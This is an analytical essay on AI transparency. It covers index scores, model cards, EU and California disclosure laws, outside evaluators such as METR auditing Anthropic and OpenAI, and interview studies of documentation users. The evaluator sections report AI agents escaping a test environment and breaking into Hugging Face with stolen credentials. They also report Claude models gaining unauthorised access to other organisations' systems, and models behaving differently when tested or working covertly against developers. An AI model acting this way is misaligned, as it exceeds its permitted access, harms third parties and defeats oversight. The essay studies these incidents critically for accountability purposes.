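IBM scored 95 in 2025, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. The other ten companies scored below 50: Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released models that anyone can download, yet none of them scored above 32.

The three leaders all sell mainly to other businesses. The four companies that do averaged 68, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that serve mainly consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on a model's risks when they build on it. If so, the companies with the largest number of ordinary users have the least commercial reason to publish.

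Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. They met 15% of those indicators on average, and eight of the thirteen companies met none. The averages were 25% for how much people use the models and for what, 26% for computing power, and 29% for who uses the models and in which products. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory.

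Test results were much easier to find. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, although only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four published tests of risks at release. The reverse was true on Hugging Face in 2022, where three-quarters of model cards had a section on training and fewer than a sixth had one on evaluation. Large companies have reason to advertise their scores and keep quiet about their data, while a small team loses little by listing its training settings. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits and competition as explanations.

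Some companies explain what they withhold better than others. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence justification, citing competitive advantage and intellectual property, for 27 indicators. Google gave reasons for some of its gaps that were specific enough for outsiders to dispute, such as that details of training data could help someone plant harmful material in it. IBM earned every point on data and computing power, so a company can disclose this information if it wants to. But IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, and companies spending far more on a single model probably have more to protect.

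### Which indicators a user could act on

The table sorts some of the 2025 indicators into procedural and behavioural, and gives the number of companies that satisfied each. The last column is a judgement about someone who only uses a chatbot.

| Indicator | Kind | Companies, of 13 | Could an end-user act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | Procedural | 5 | No |
| Computing power for the final training run | Procedural | 2 | Hardly, unless energy use affects their choice |
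| Outside parties hired to assess risks | Procedural | 5 | Hardly |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Procedural | 0 | No, but a researcher needs it to interpret scores |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | Procedural | 13 | Yes, to avoid breaking the rules |
| Log of changes to the model | Procedural | 13 | Sometimes, if a familiar task stops working |
| Results of capability tests | Behavioural | 12 | Sometimes, to choose between products |
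| Results of risk tests | Behavioural | 4 | Sometimes, to decide what not to use it for |
| Measured effect of safeguards | Behavioural | 3 | Rarely |

The indicators most useful to end-users concern their own data. Someone who learns that a company trains its models on conversations can stop sharing medical details or look for a way to opt out. But the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, do not explain whether and how the companies remove a person's data from their training material when that person asks for deletion.

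A few other indicators could help, such as whether users can see the reasoning trace, what the model should refuse to do and how to send feedback. On a generous count, an end-user could act on about a dozen of the 100 indicators. None of them covers whether the product shows how reliable a particular answer is, which is what the person with two boxes of tablets most needs to know. The Index is not designed to measure this. It mostly collects information that researchers, customers and policymakers would need, and end-users benefit if those readers put pressure on the companies.

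### Error rates for people who can use them

Published test results are more directly useful to a reader who has to configure a tool. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to detect child sexual abuse material. It announced the tool in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* and published a model card the same day (OpenAI, 2026). Platforms already recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints. The classifier estimates whether a previously unidentified image, including one made with AI, might be abusive.

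The card has a narrow readership. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation must apply for access and have a way to review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. ROOST makes a free moderation tool that works with the classifier.

An organisation that uses a classifier to find images of child abuse has to set a threshold for how suspicious an image must look before the system flags it. Recall is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are abusive. A lower threshold catches more abuse but usually gives reviewers more harmless images to check, while a higher one leaves more abused children undetected.

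Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If that held elsewhere, a team that now checks 10,000 flagged images a month would check about 5,200. However, OpenAI based the estimate on images its own users uploaded, and other platforms receive different ones. Early partners measured different things, so their results are hard to combine with OpenAI's estimate. Reviewers at one company confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while another company reported that a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban.

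Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out a large gap in recall between racial groups. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive test images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. An organisation that reads the model card can respond by lowering its detection threshold, sending more borderline images to human reviewers or keeping a second detection method running.

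Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the original model card proposal, is one of the specialists who made this assessment. They argue that error rates help organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve people, and that the gaps would exist even if they were hidden. They also note that other makers of such classifiers publish no cards, so nobody can tell whether rival tools are fairer. Their article appeared eight days after the card, too early to know whether any organisation had changed its settings. Still, these readers can make a specific decision, and the card contains numbers relevant to it.

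### From two pages to 28,000 words

General-purpose models are hard to describe in such a focused document, and the original two-page format has given way to documents like Anthropic's, which has 200-odd pages. A summary of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is labelled "28k words", apparently the length of the source document. That is nearly 150 times the length of the average model card on Hugging Face in 2022, and would take about two hours to read.

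Longer documentation does not necessarily fill the gaps that the Index found. Wan and colleagues observe that companies' model cards and technical reports generally omit essential facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Six of the thirteen companies met none of the indicators in that area. Most of the added pages describe tests, and few people choosing a chatbot will read them.

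The label comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards. Its 28 cards cover models from nine developers, and each has a picture, a few scores and a short, plain-language description. Astra's card has a capability score of 99. Its description starts with Astra's results in advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games, followed by the business-process tests, where Astra still leaves much of the work unfinished. Visitors can compare two models and look for gaps in what the developers report.

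Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, say they made the set of trading cards because the evidence is so hard to compare. Developers often run different tests, and when they report the same one, they may use different versions, tools or settings. The leading models all score near the top on several familiar tests, so small differences mean little. A trading card makes the results quicker to read but cannot remove these problems, and a single number such as 99 may hide them. The plain sentence about unfinished business tasks is probably more useful to most readers because it names a kind of work they should check.

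## What the law requires developers to disclose, and to whom

Most of the thirteen companies in the 2025 Index published little about their training data. The European Union and California now require some disclosure, but much of the information goes to regulators or to other companies. The disclosure made directly to end-users is mostly a notice that they are dealing with AI.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers, which develop a system or model and market it under their own name, and on deployers, which use a system professionally. Article 50 covers notices and labels, and Article 53 covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. California has three laws: SB 942 on AI-generated media, AB 2013 on training data and SB 53 on developers of the most powerful models.

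Lawmakers have postponed some of these duties. In July 2026, the EU amended its Act to delay the rules for high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation. California delayed SB 942 from January to August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The dates below reflect both changes.

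| Duty | Recipient | Kind of transparency | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50: notice that one is dealing with an AI system | End-user | Neither | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50: machine-readable mark in AI-made content | Anyone with software that reads it | Neither | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Article 50: labels on deepfakes and some published text | Viewer or reader | Neither | 2 August 2026 |
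| Article 53: technical documentation | Authorities, on request | Both | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 53: documentation for integrating a model | Builders using the model | Both | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 53: summary of training content | Public | Procedural | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Article 13: instructions for a high-risk system | Deployers | Both | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, by type of system |
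| SB 942: disclosures in AI-made media, and a detection tool | Users and viewers | Neither | 2 August 2026 |
| AB 2013: summary of training data | Public | Procedural | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53: safety framework and reports on models | Public | Both | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53: internal risk assessments and safety incidents | State of California | Both | 1 January 2026 |

Labels and notices count as "neither" because they identify something as AI without describing how the system was built or how it behaves. The EU could not enforce Article 53 in the article's first year. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained that power on 2 August 2026.

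### Notices that something is AI

The European Commission's copy of the amended *Article 50* requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Someone who opens a well-known chatbot to ask about ibuprofen may therefore get no notice. The duty matters more if the same person rings a pharmacy and a synthetic voice answers, because they might not otherwise realise it is AI.

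Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the European Commission's guidance, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a spell-check does not count as review. A deployer also cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark to label a deepfake, because viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools. A company that uses software to infer people's emotions must tell them that the software is running, but Article 50 does not require it to say what the software is for.

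The Commission expects the chatbot notice to help people "calibrate their trust". It may do so in a general way, by making callers more cautious about everything the synthetic voice says. But it cannot help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because the notice is the same for both.

According to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), SB 942 applies to providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users and covers images, video and audio. It does not cover text, such as an answer about medicines. *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists the law's requirements as visible disclosures, machine-readable disclosures and public detection tools. Each provider's free tool has to recognise only content from that provider's own system, so a photograph that gets a negative result from one company's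 tool could still be a fake made with another's system. Large online platforms have separate duties from January 2027.

### What authorities and builders receive

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model, including evaluation results, and to give it to the authorities on request. This is the most detailed information the article requires, and it goes to the smallest audience. The authorities must keep it confidential, and outside researchers have no right to it under the article.

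Builders get separate documentation, which should give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the type and origin of its data, and the methods used to curate that data. The Index found that companies' public documents generally omit a model's size and architecture, so builders should now receive facts that the public does not.

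The list does not expressly include test results, which is a strange gap. A company building the medicines app could learn how many parameters the model has but not how often it misses a dangerous drug combination. The company could argue that it needs error rates to understand the model's limits, and the wording of Article 53 would support that argument. But the same article lets providers protect trade secrets, and even a cooperative provider may never have run the test the company needs.

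Providers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, and every provider must publish the training summary.

SB 53 makes more information about model behaviour public. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers must publish reports on a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk-assessment results and outside evaluations. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 gives the threshold for "large" as $500 million in annual revenue and lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model as examples of catastrophic risk. Companies send summaries of their internal assessments to the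 state, which also receives reports of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher can use the public reports to see which risks a company says it tested for. The reports are unlikely to help a user who asks a model about ibuprofen, because bad advice about it is not a catastrophic risk in this sense.

### What a training-data summary reveals

The EU and California both require a public summary of training data, but the EU also requires providers to use a common template. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes its three parts: general information, a list of data sources, and certain data processing steps. For data scraped from the web, providers must name their crawlers (the programs that collect pages), the collection period and the top 10% of domains. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

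The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the reasons for requiring the summary. Copyright holders need to know what a provider used before they can enforce their rights. People whose personal data may be in the training data can check in one place whether the provider scraped the web or used conversations with its products. Developers building on the model can judge how diverse the data is, and researchers can study its limitations and possible harms.

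The template is more useful to rights holders with large websites than to those with small ones, because it ranks domains by how much content the provider took from them. A provider that scraped two million domains would list the top 200,000. Those would probably include any large newspaper's site, but not a novelist's personal website with three short stories. The novelist could ask the provider directly, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer such requests. The AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work.

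The template gives researchers the amount of each type of data only in three very broad ranges, and it leaves out the exact mix of sources. But it requires providers to name large public datasets. A researcher who knows that one of these datasets contains the questions from a popular test has reason to distrust the model's score on that test. This is useful because the companies in the 2025 Index did not disclose such overlaps themselves. A dataset's absence from the list is much weaker evidence that the model was not trained on the questions, because they could also have come from scraped pages or a private collection.

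In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report finding only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, after what they call an exhaustive search. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared. The AI Office could not yet impose fines, so these findings describe behaviour before enforcement and may be out of date. The researchers also devised 242 checks for the quality of a summary, which assess transparency, such as whether the information is clear and complete, separately from usefulness, or whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

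AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, including copyrighted material, personal information and how the developer cleaned the data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on its brief to the appeals court, argues that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. This is more convincing for citizens, who may want to vote or campaign on how companies collect data, than for consumers, who would struggle to choose a chatbot by comparing lists of broad data categories that look much alike.

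### The decisions behind a dataset

A more detailed list of training data might still omit the most important information. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why its makers chose those contents or how anyone could contest the choice. OpenAI's California disclosure, for example, names public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data, but copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their own work is included.

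Orr's best example is the web crawler. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run their own, and outsiders do not know how these crawlers find new pages or which ones they collect first. Earlier research suggests that crawlers' rules for choosing pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Speakers of a smaller language might learn from a summary that their language is scarce in the data, but to challenge this they would need to know whether few pages existed, the crawler ranked them low or an engineer filtered them out.

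The EU template is designed to keep some of this information confidential, including, according to the Commission's notice, exactly how providers curate data. Yet the Act requires providers to describe their curation methods to builders, so they have to write at least some of it down. Commercial secrecy is the obstacle to publishing more, and a legislature could give it less weight.

A rights holder may not need to know why a provider chose its sources, though Orr is right that a list of sources cannot explain this. A newspaper that wants to sue or negotiate a licence has to show that the provider copied its articles, and how the crawler prioritised pages matters less. A legal duty to give reasons also might not produce honest ones. Records made at the time would be better evidence, because dataset documentation, as Orr notes, tends to turn improvised decisions into a tidy story afterwards,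 and a company writing for a regulator would have an even stronger motive to do that.

### Starting from the reader's decision

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) proposes that companies first identify who will read a report and what that reader has to decide. It borrows the idea of material information from financial reporting, where a fact is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of the report's main users. Investors might need to know which executive is responsible for AI risk. Benchmark scores would mean little to them but could be useful to a researcher or a customer. The paper also proposes that reports appear on a regular schedule and in a standard format, so that readers can compare companies and years.

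Wallace and Allison-Hope both have a professional interest in the subject. Wallace is head of corporate governance, risk and responsible practice at the Partnership on AI, which has published draft recommendations on corporate disclosure that the article promotes. Allison-Hope is an independent consultant whose clients include the Partnership. They disclose these ties and add that much of their work concerns investors.

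Their test explains some of the differences between the laws. The EU's training summary has an identifiable reader, the rights holder deciding whether to make a claim, and its common template makes summaries easier to compare than California's twelve topics do. The approach is weak because a company that chooses its own audience can also choose which facts are material. Article 53 partly avoids this by naming the recipients and setting the minimum information each must receive.

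The decision end-users face most often is whether to believe an answer, but no provision in the table requires a chatbot to show how likely a particular reply is to be correct. The closest provision, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its level of accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. Those instructions go to the deployer and would describe the system's general performance rather than a single answer. A general chatbot would probably not count as high-risk just because somebody asked it about medicines.

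Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has the right to ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's part in it. The July amendment did not postpone this article, but it delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the right probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Someone refused a loan could use the explanation to decide whether to complain, but it would come from the lender, which may know little more about the system than what is in its instructions.

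## What outside evaluators need in order to check a developer's claims

The EU's AI Act gives outside researchers no right to a developer's technical documentation, so anyone who wants more than the public documents has to negotiate with the company. Safety researchers seek this access because a system card or risk report is largely the developer's account of its own tests, and they can't find errors in records they can't see. Several companies have recently let outside evaluators examine internal records, and some have given evaluators desks in their offices.

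### A low risk and weak evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks its models might pose. In it, Anthropic claimed that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post for security specialists on the blog ai.rud.is, the previous rating was "very low".

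Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. For example, it argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company's tests missed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training against misalignment. The next model may be too capable for that reasoning to hold. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident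 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR read an internal version of the report, with examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. The public now knows from the review that METR found the withheld examples unfavorable to Anthropic's monitoring, but still cannot judge whether METR interpreted them correctly.

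The reviewers worked only from the internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback led to minor changes but altered no conclusions. The possibility of a veto might still have made the reviewers more cautious, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

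### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had much more information for its next review, on the risk that AI would automate research and development. For this *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

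*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote about how much AI had sped up its research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

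The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. An outsider could have read "not yet by a factor of 2" as 1.3 or 1.9, and only someone with the private figures could have corrected a wrong guess.

Access can also expose ordinary mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions. METR accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report alone.

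### Why a finished model is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, raises three objections to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). First, a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst harm could happen then. Second, many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Third, a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

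In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Apollo uses this incident as its main example. It argues that testing the final model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Evaluators would have needed access to OpenAI's training and testing while they were under way.

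Preparing records for an outsider can reveal a problem the developer missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, which found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff discovered transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

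Anthropic found the fourth case after METR's request for material led it to look again. This example supports giving evaluators access to raw records as well as reports, because an honest report on the first search would have described only three incidents. It is only one example, though, and Anthropic might eventually have found the missing transcripts without the request.

### What the new agreements allow

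On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire specialises in analysing models' internal workings.

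| Agreement | Scope | What the evaluator can publish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with employee-like access | Results of its risk assessments, without a company veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months; whether models work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports | Redaction of confidential information; restrictions on using what employees say |
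| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Independent findings | Redaction of confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | One report, under Transluce's editorial control | Redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Findings as the work proceeds | Redaction of confidential information |

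OpenAI can also ask the evaluators to delay publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

The biggest difference is who decides where to look. An evaluator with employee-like access can follow an unexpected lead from one system to another. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic on employee-level access.

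An evaluator with broad access may still be unable to publish everything it learns. In METR's November review, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These rights let evaluators at least warn the public when missing information matters.

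The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to offset. Transluce will examine at least one such model, the kind Apollo's argument about internal use concerns. If Transluce finds a serious fault in one, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, but the public will get only the results for released models.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

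Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records exist and which results were surprising. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, and gives both sides' accounts of why.

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

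OpenAI told Korbak that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job and that the company had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The letter also warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

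Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. OpenAI did not say publicly what the researchers had shared, so outsiders cannot tell which happened. Either way, employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired will probably tell evaluators less.

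The November agreements only partly address this. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistaken remark, but it also lets the company block an accurate one that Apollo can't verify independently. Apollo can then disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

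### Reasons for withholding information

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

The security concern also applies to evaluators, since every organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR reports on its website that it had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the risk by having evaluators work on site with company equipment.

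Evaluators accept that some findings should stay private for a time. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes security vulnerabilities from flaws in a model's behaviour. The laboratory gives developers advance notice of a vulnerability if attackers could exploit it and a specific fix is feasible. It wants more freedom to publish on behavioural flaws, which make up most of what it studies. This is sensible because a report that a model deceives its users helps an attacker much less than instructions for disabling its safeguards would.

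Developers can justify withholding some numbers as trade secrets, but rarely the conclusions they draw from them. Anthropic could have written "roughly two" without revealing how it measured the speed of its research. Redactions are harder to avoid when the evidence itself is secret, such as the design of a training run. In those cases, an evaluator can state how much its conclusion depends on the redacted material.

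Privacy could also justify limits on what a company shares, since transcripts may contain what customers or employees typed. But much of what evaluators ask for is not customer data. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts covered mainly tests and training exercises, and METR's work at OpenAI concerns a training run. A company could share such material without sharing customers' conversations.

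### Checking on users' behalf

End-users will never have this access, and few could use it. They benefit when an evaluator's work leads a company to fix a fault or disclose an incident, as when Anthropic found the fourth break-in and told the organisation affected. But they have to trust the evaluator as well as the developer.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that trust in METR as a check on Anthropic is misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

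Evaluators' small size may be the easiest of these problems to fix, as METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A more serious problem is that developers can revoke evaluators' access. A bank examiner has a regulator's legal powers, while METR can only publish its findings or complain publicly that the company shut it out. Publicity may be enough to restrain a company, but only if the company still values its reputation for safety.

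METR's record so far is inconclusive. In all three of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described here, it accepted the overall rating but criticised the evidence. An honest evaluator would do this if the risk really was low, but so might one reluctant to contradict the developer on the main point. The published criticisms are some evidence of independence, but three reviews of one company by one evaluator are a small sample, and none covers a case in which the risk later proved to be high. The OpenAI pilots are too recent to add much, since Transluce was due to start only in early December.

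Reliance on one organisation would matter less if others could repeat its work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, makes this point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), calling for expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. A second team could repeat a test on a released model, but it could repeat one that used confidential training records only if the company gave it access too.

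METR's reviews, like the reports that SB 53 requires, cover catastrophic risks, so even a perfect review would not help the person deciding whether to take ibuprofen with an anticoagulant. Someone would have to test the medical answers separately.

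## Interviews with builders and readers of documentation

An outside evaluator such as METR can list the records it needs. Most other people have never had to make such a list, so researchers interview them, show them documents or watch them work. These studies are small, usually with ten to fifty participants.

### Explanations that stayed with the engineers

By 2019 there were several methods for explaining a single prediction, and researchers often promoted them as a way to inform the people affected. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations to find out who saw the explanations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use such methods. The rest described what their organisations had deployed, and most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI.

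The most common audience for explanations was the engineers themselves, who used them to check a model before release. At one company, they found that a program meant to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth instead, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. Specialists such as loan officers and content moderators were the next most common audience, and customers rarely saw an explanation.

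The interviewees gave practical reasons for not showing explanations to customers. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was too slow. When engineers let it finish, it tended to pick out drivers who were unlike anyone else. In other organisations, the explanations contradicted specialists' judgement, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern. An engineer can treat such an explanation as a sign of a fault, but a customer would take it as the reason for the decision. Some explanations also risked exposing private training data.

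These interviews predate today's chatbots, but later work found similar priorities. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, surveyed 52 builders, only 19 of whom completed the whole questionnaire, and interviewed seven. The builders still concentrated on accuracy and debugging, and they had little confidence in explanation tools. They also said their leaders rarely made transparency a priority, partly because the law put little pressure on them. Better methods would not remove this organisational obstacle. All the participants worked on transparency, so builders in general may well have paid it less attention.

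Engineers can also misread the explanations they get. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into an exercise and watched eleven others try it. The exercise used census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Each participant had either SHAP or a tool for a generalised additive model. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, much as the hospital's bleeding program does.

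For one problem, the team had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The chart showed a spike at 38, but only four of the eleven participants questioned it. Another participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. An interviewer who asked only whether they understood the charts would have been misled.

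Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half did not understand what the scores on the charts meant, and for each type of chart, no more than 6% could describe them accurately. Some respondents saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model, but on average rated it about as ready for use as the other respondents did. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were more cautious about deploying the model. The study covered only two tools and one altered dataset, so it cannot show how often engineers misread current tools. Controlled experiments have since examined over-trust in other settings.

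### What readers missed in a model card

A model card is meant for a wider audience than an engineer's chart. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tested the documentation of a freely available language model for sentiment analysis (labeling sentences as positive or negative). They showed mock-ups to ten experts in fields including machine learning, language technology and ethics. They then asked 20 analysts to explore the real documentation while thinking aloud. The analysts used such models at work but had no formal training in machine learning, statistics or computer science.

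One expert, a senior researcher in language technology, said that model cards "look a lot more like a summary of an academic paper" than a general account of a model. All ten experts doubted that a non-specialist would understand the card or know how to act on it. Several wanted a plain statement of the model's purpose and guidance on what to look for. They also objected to a description of the training data as "fairly neutral", and two wanted the card to state whether anybody had tested the model for bias.

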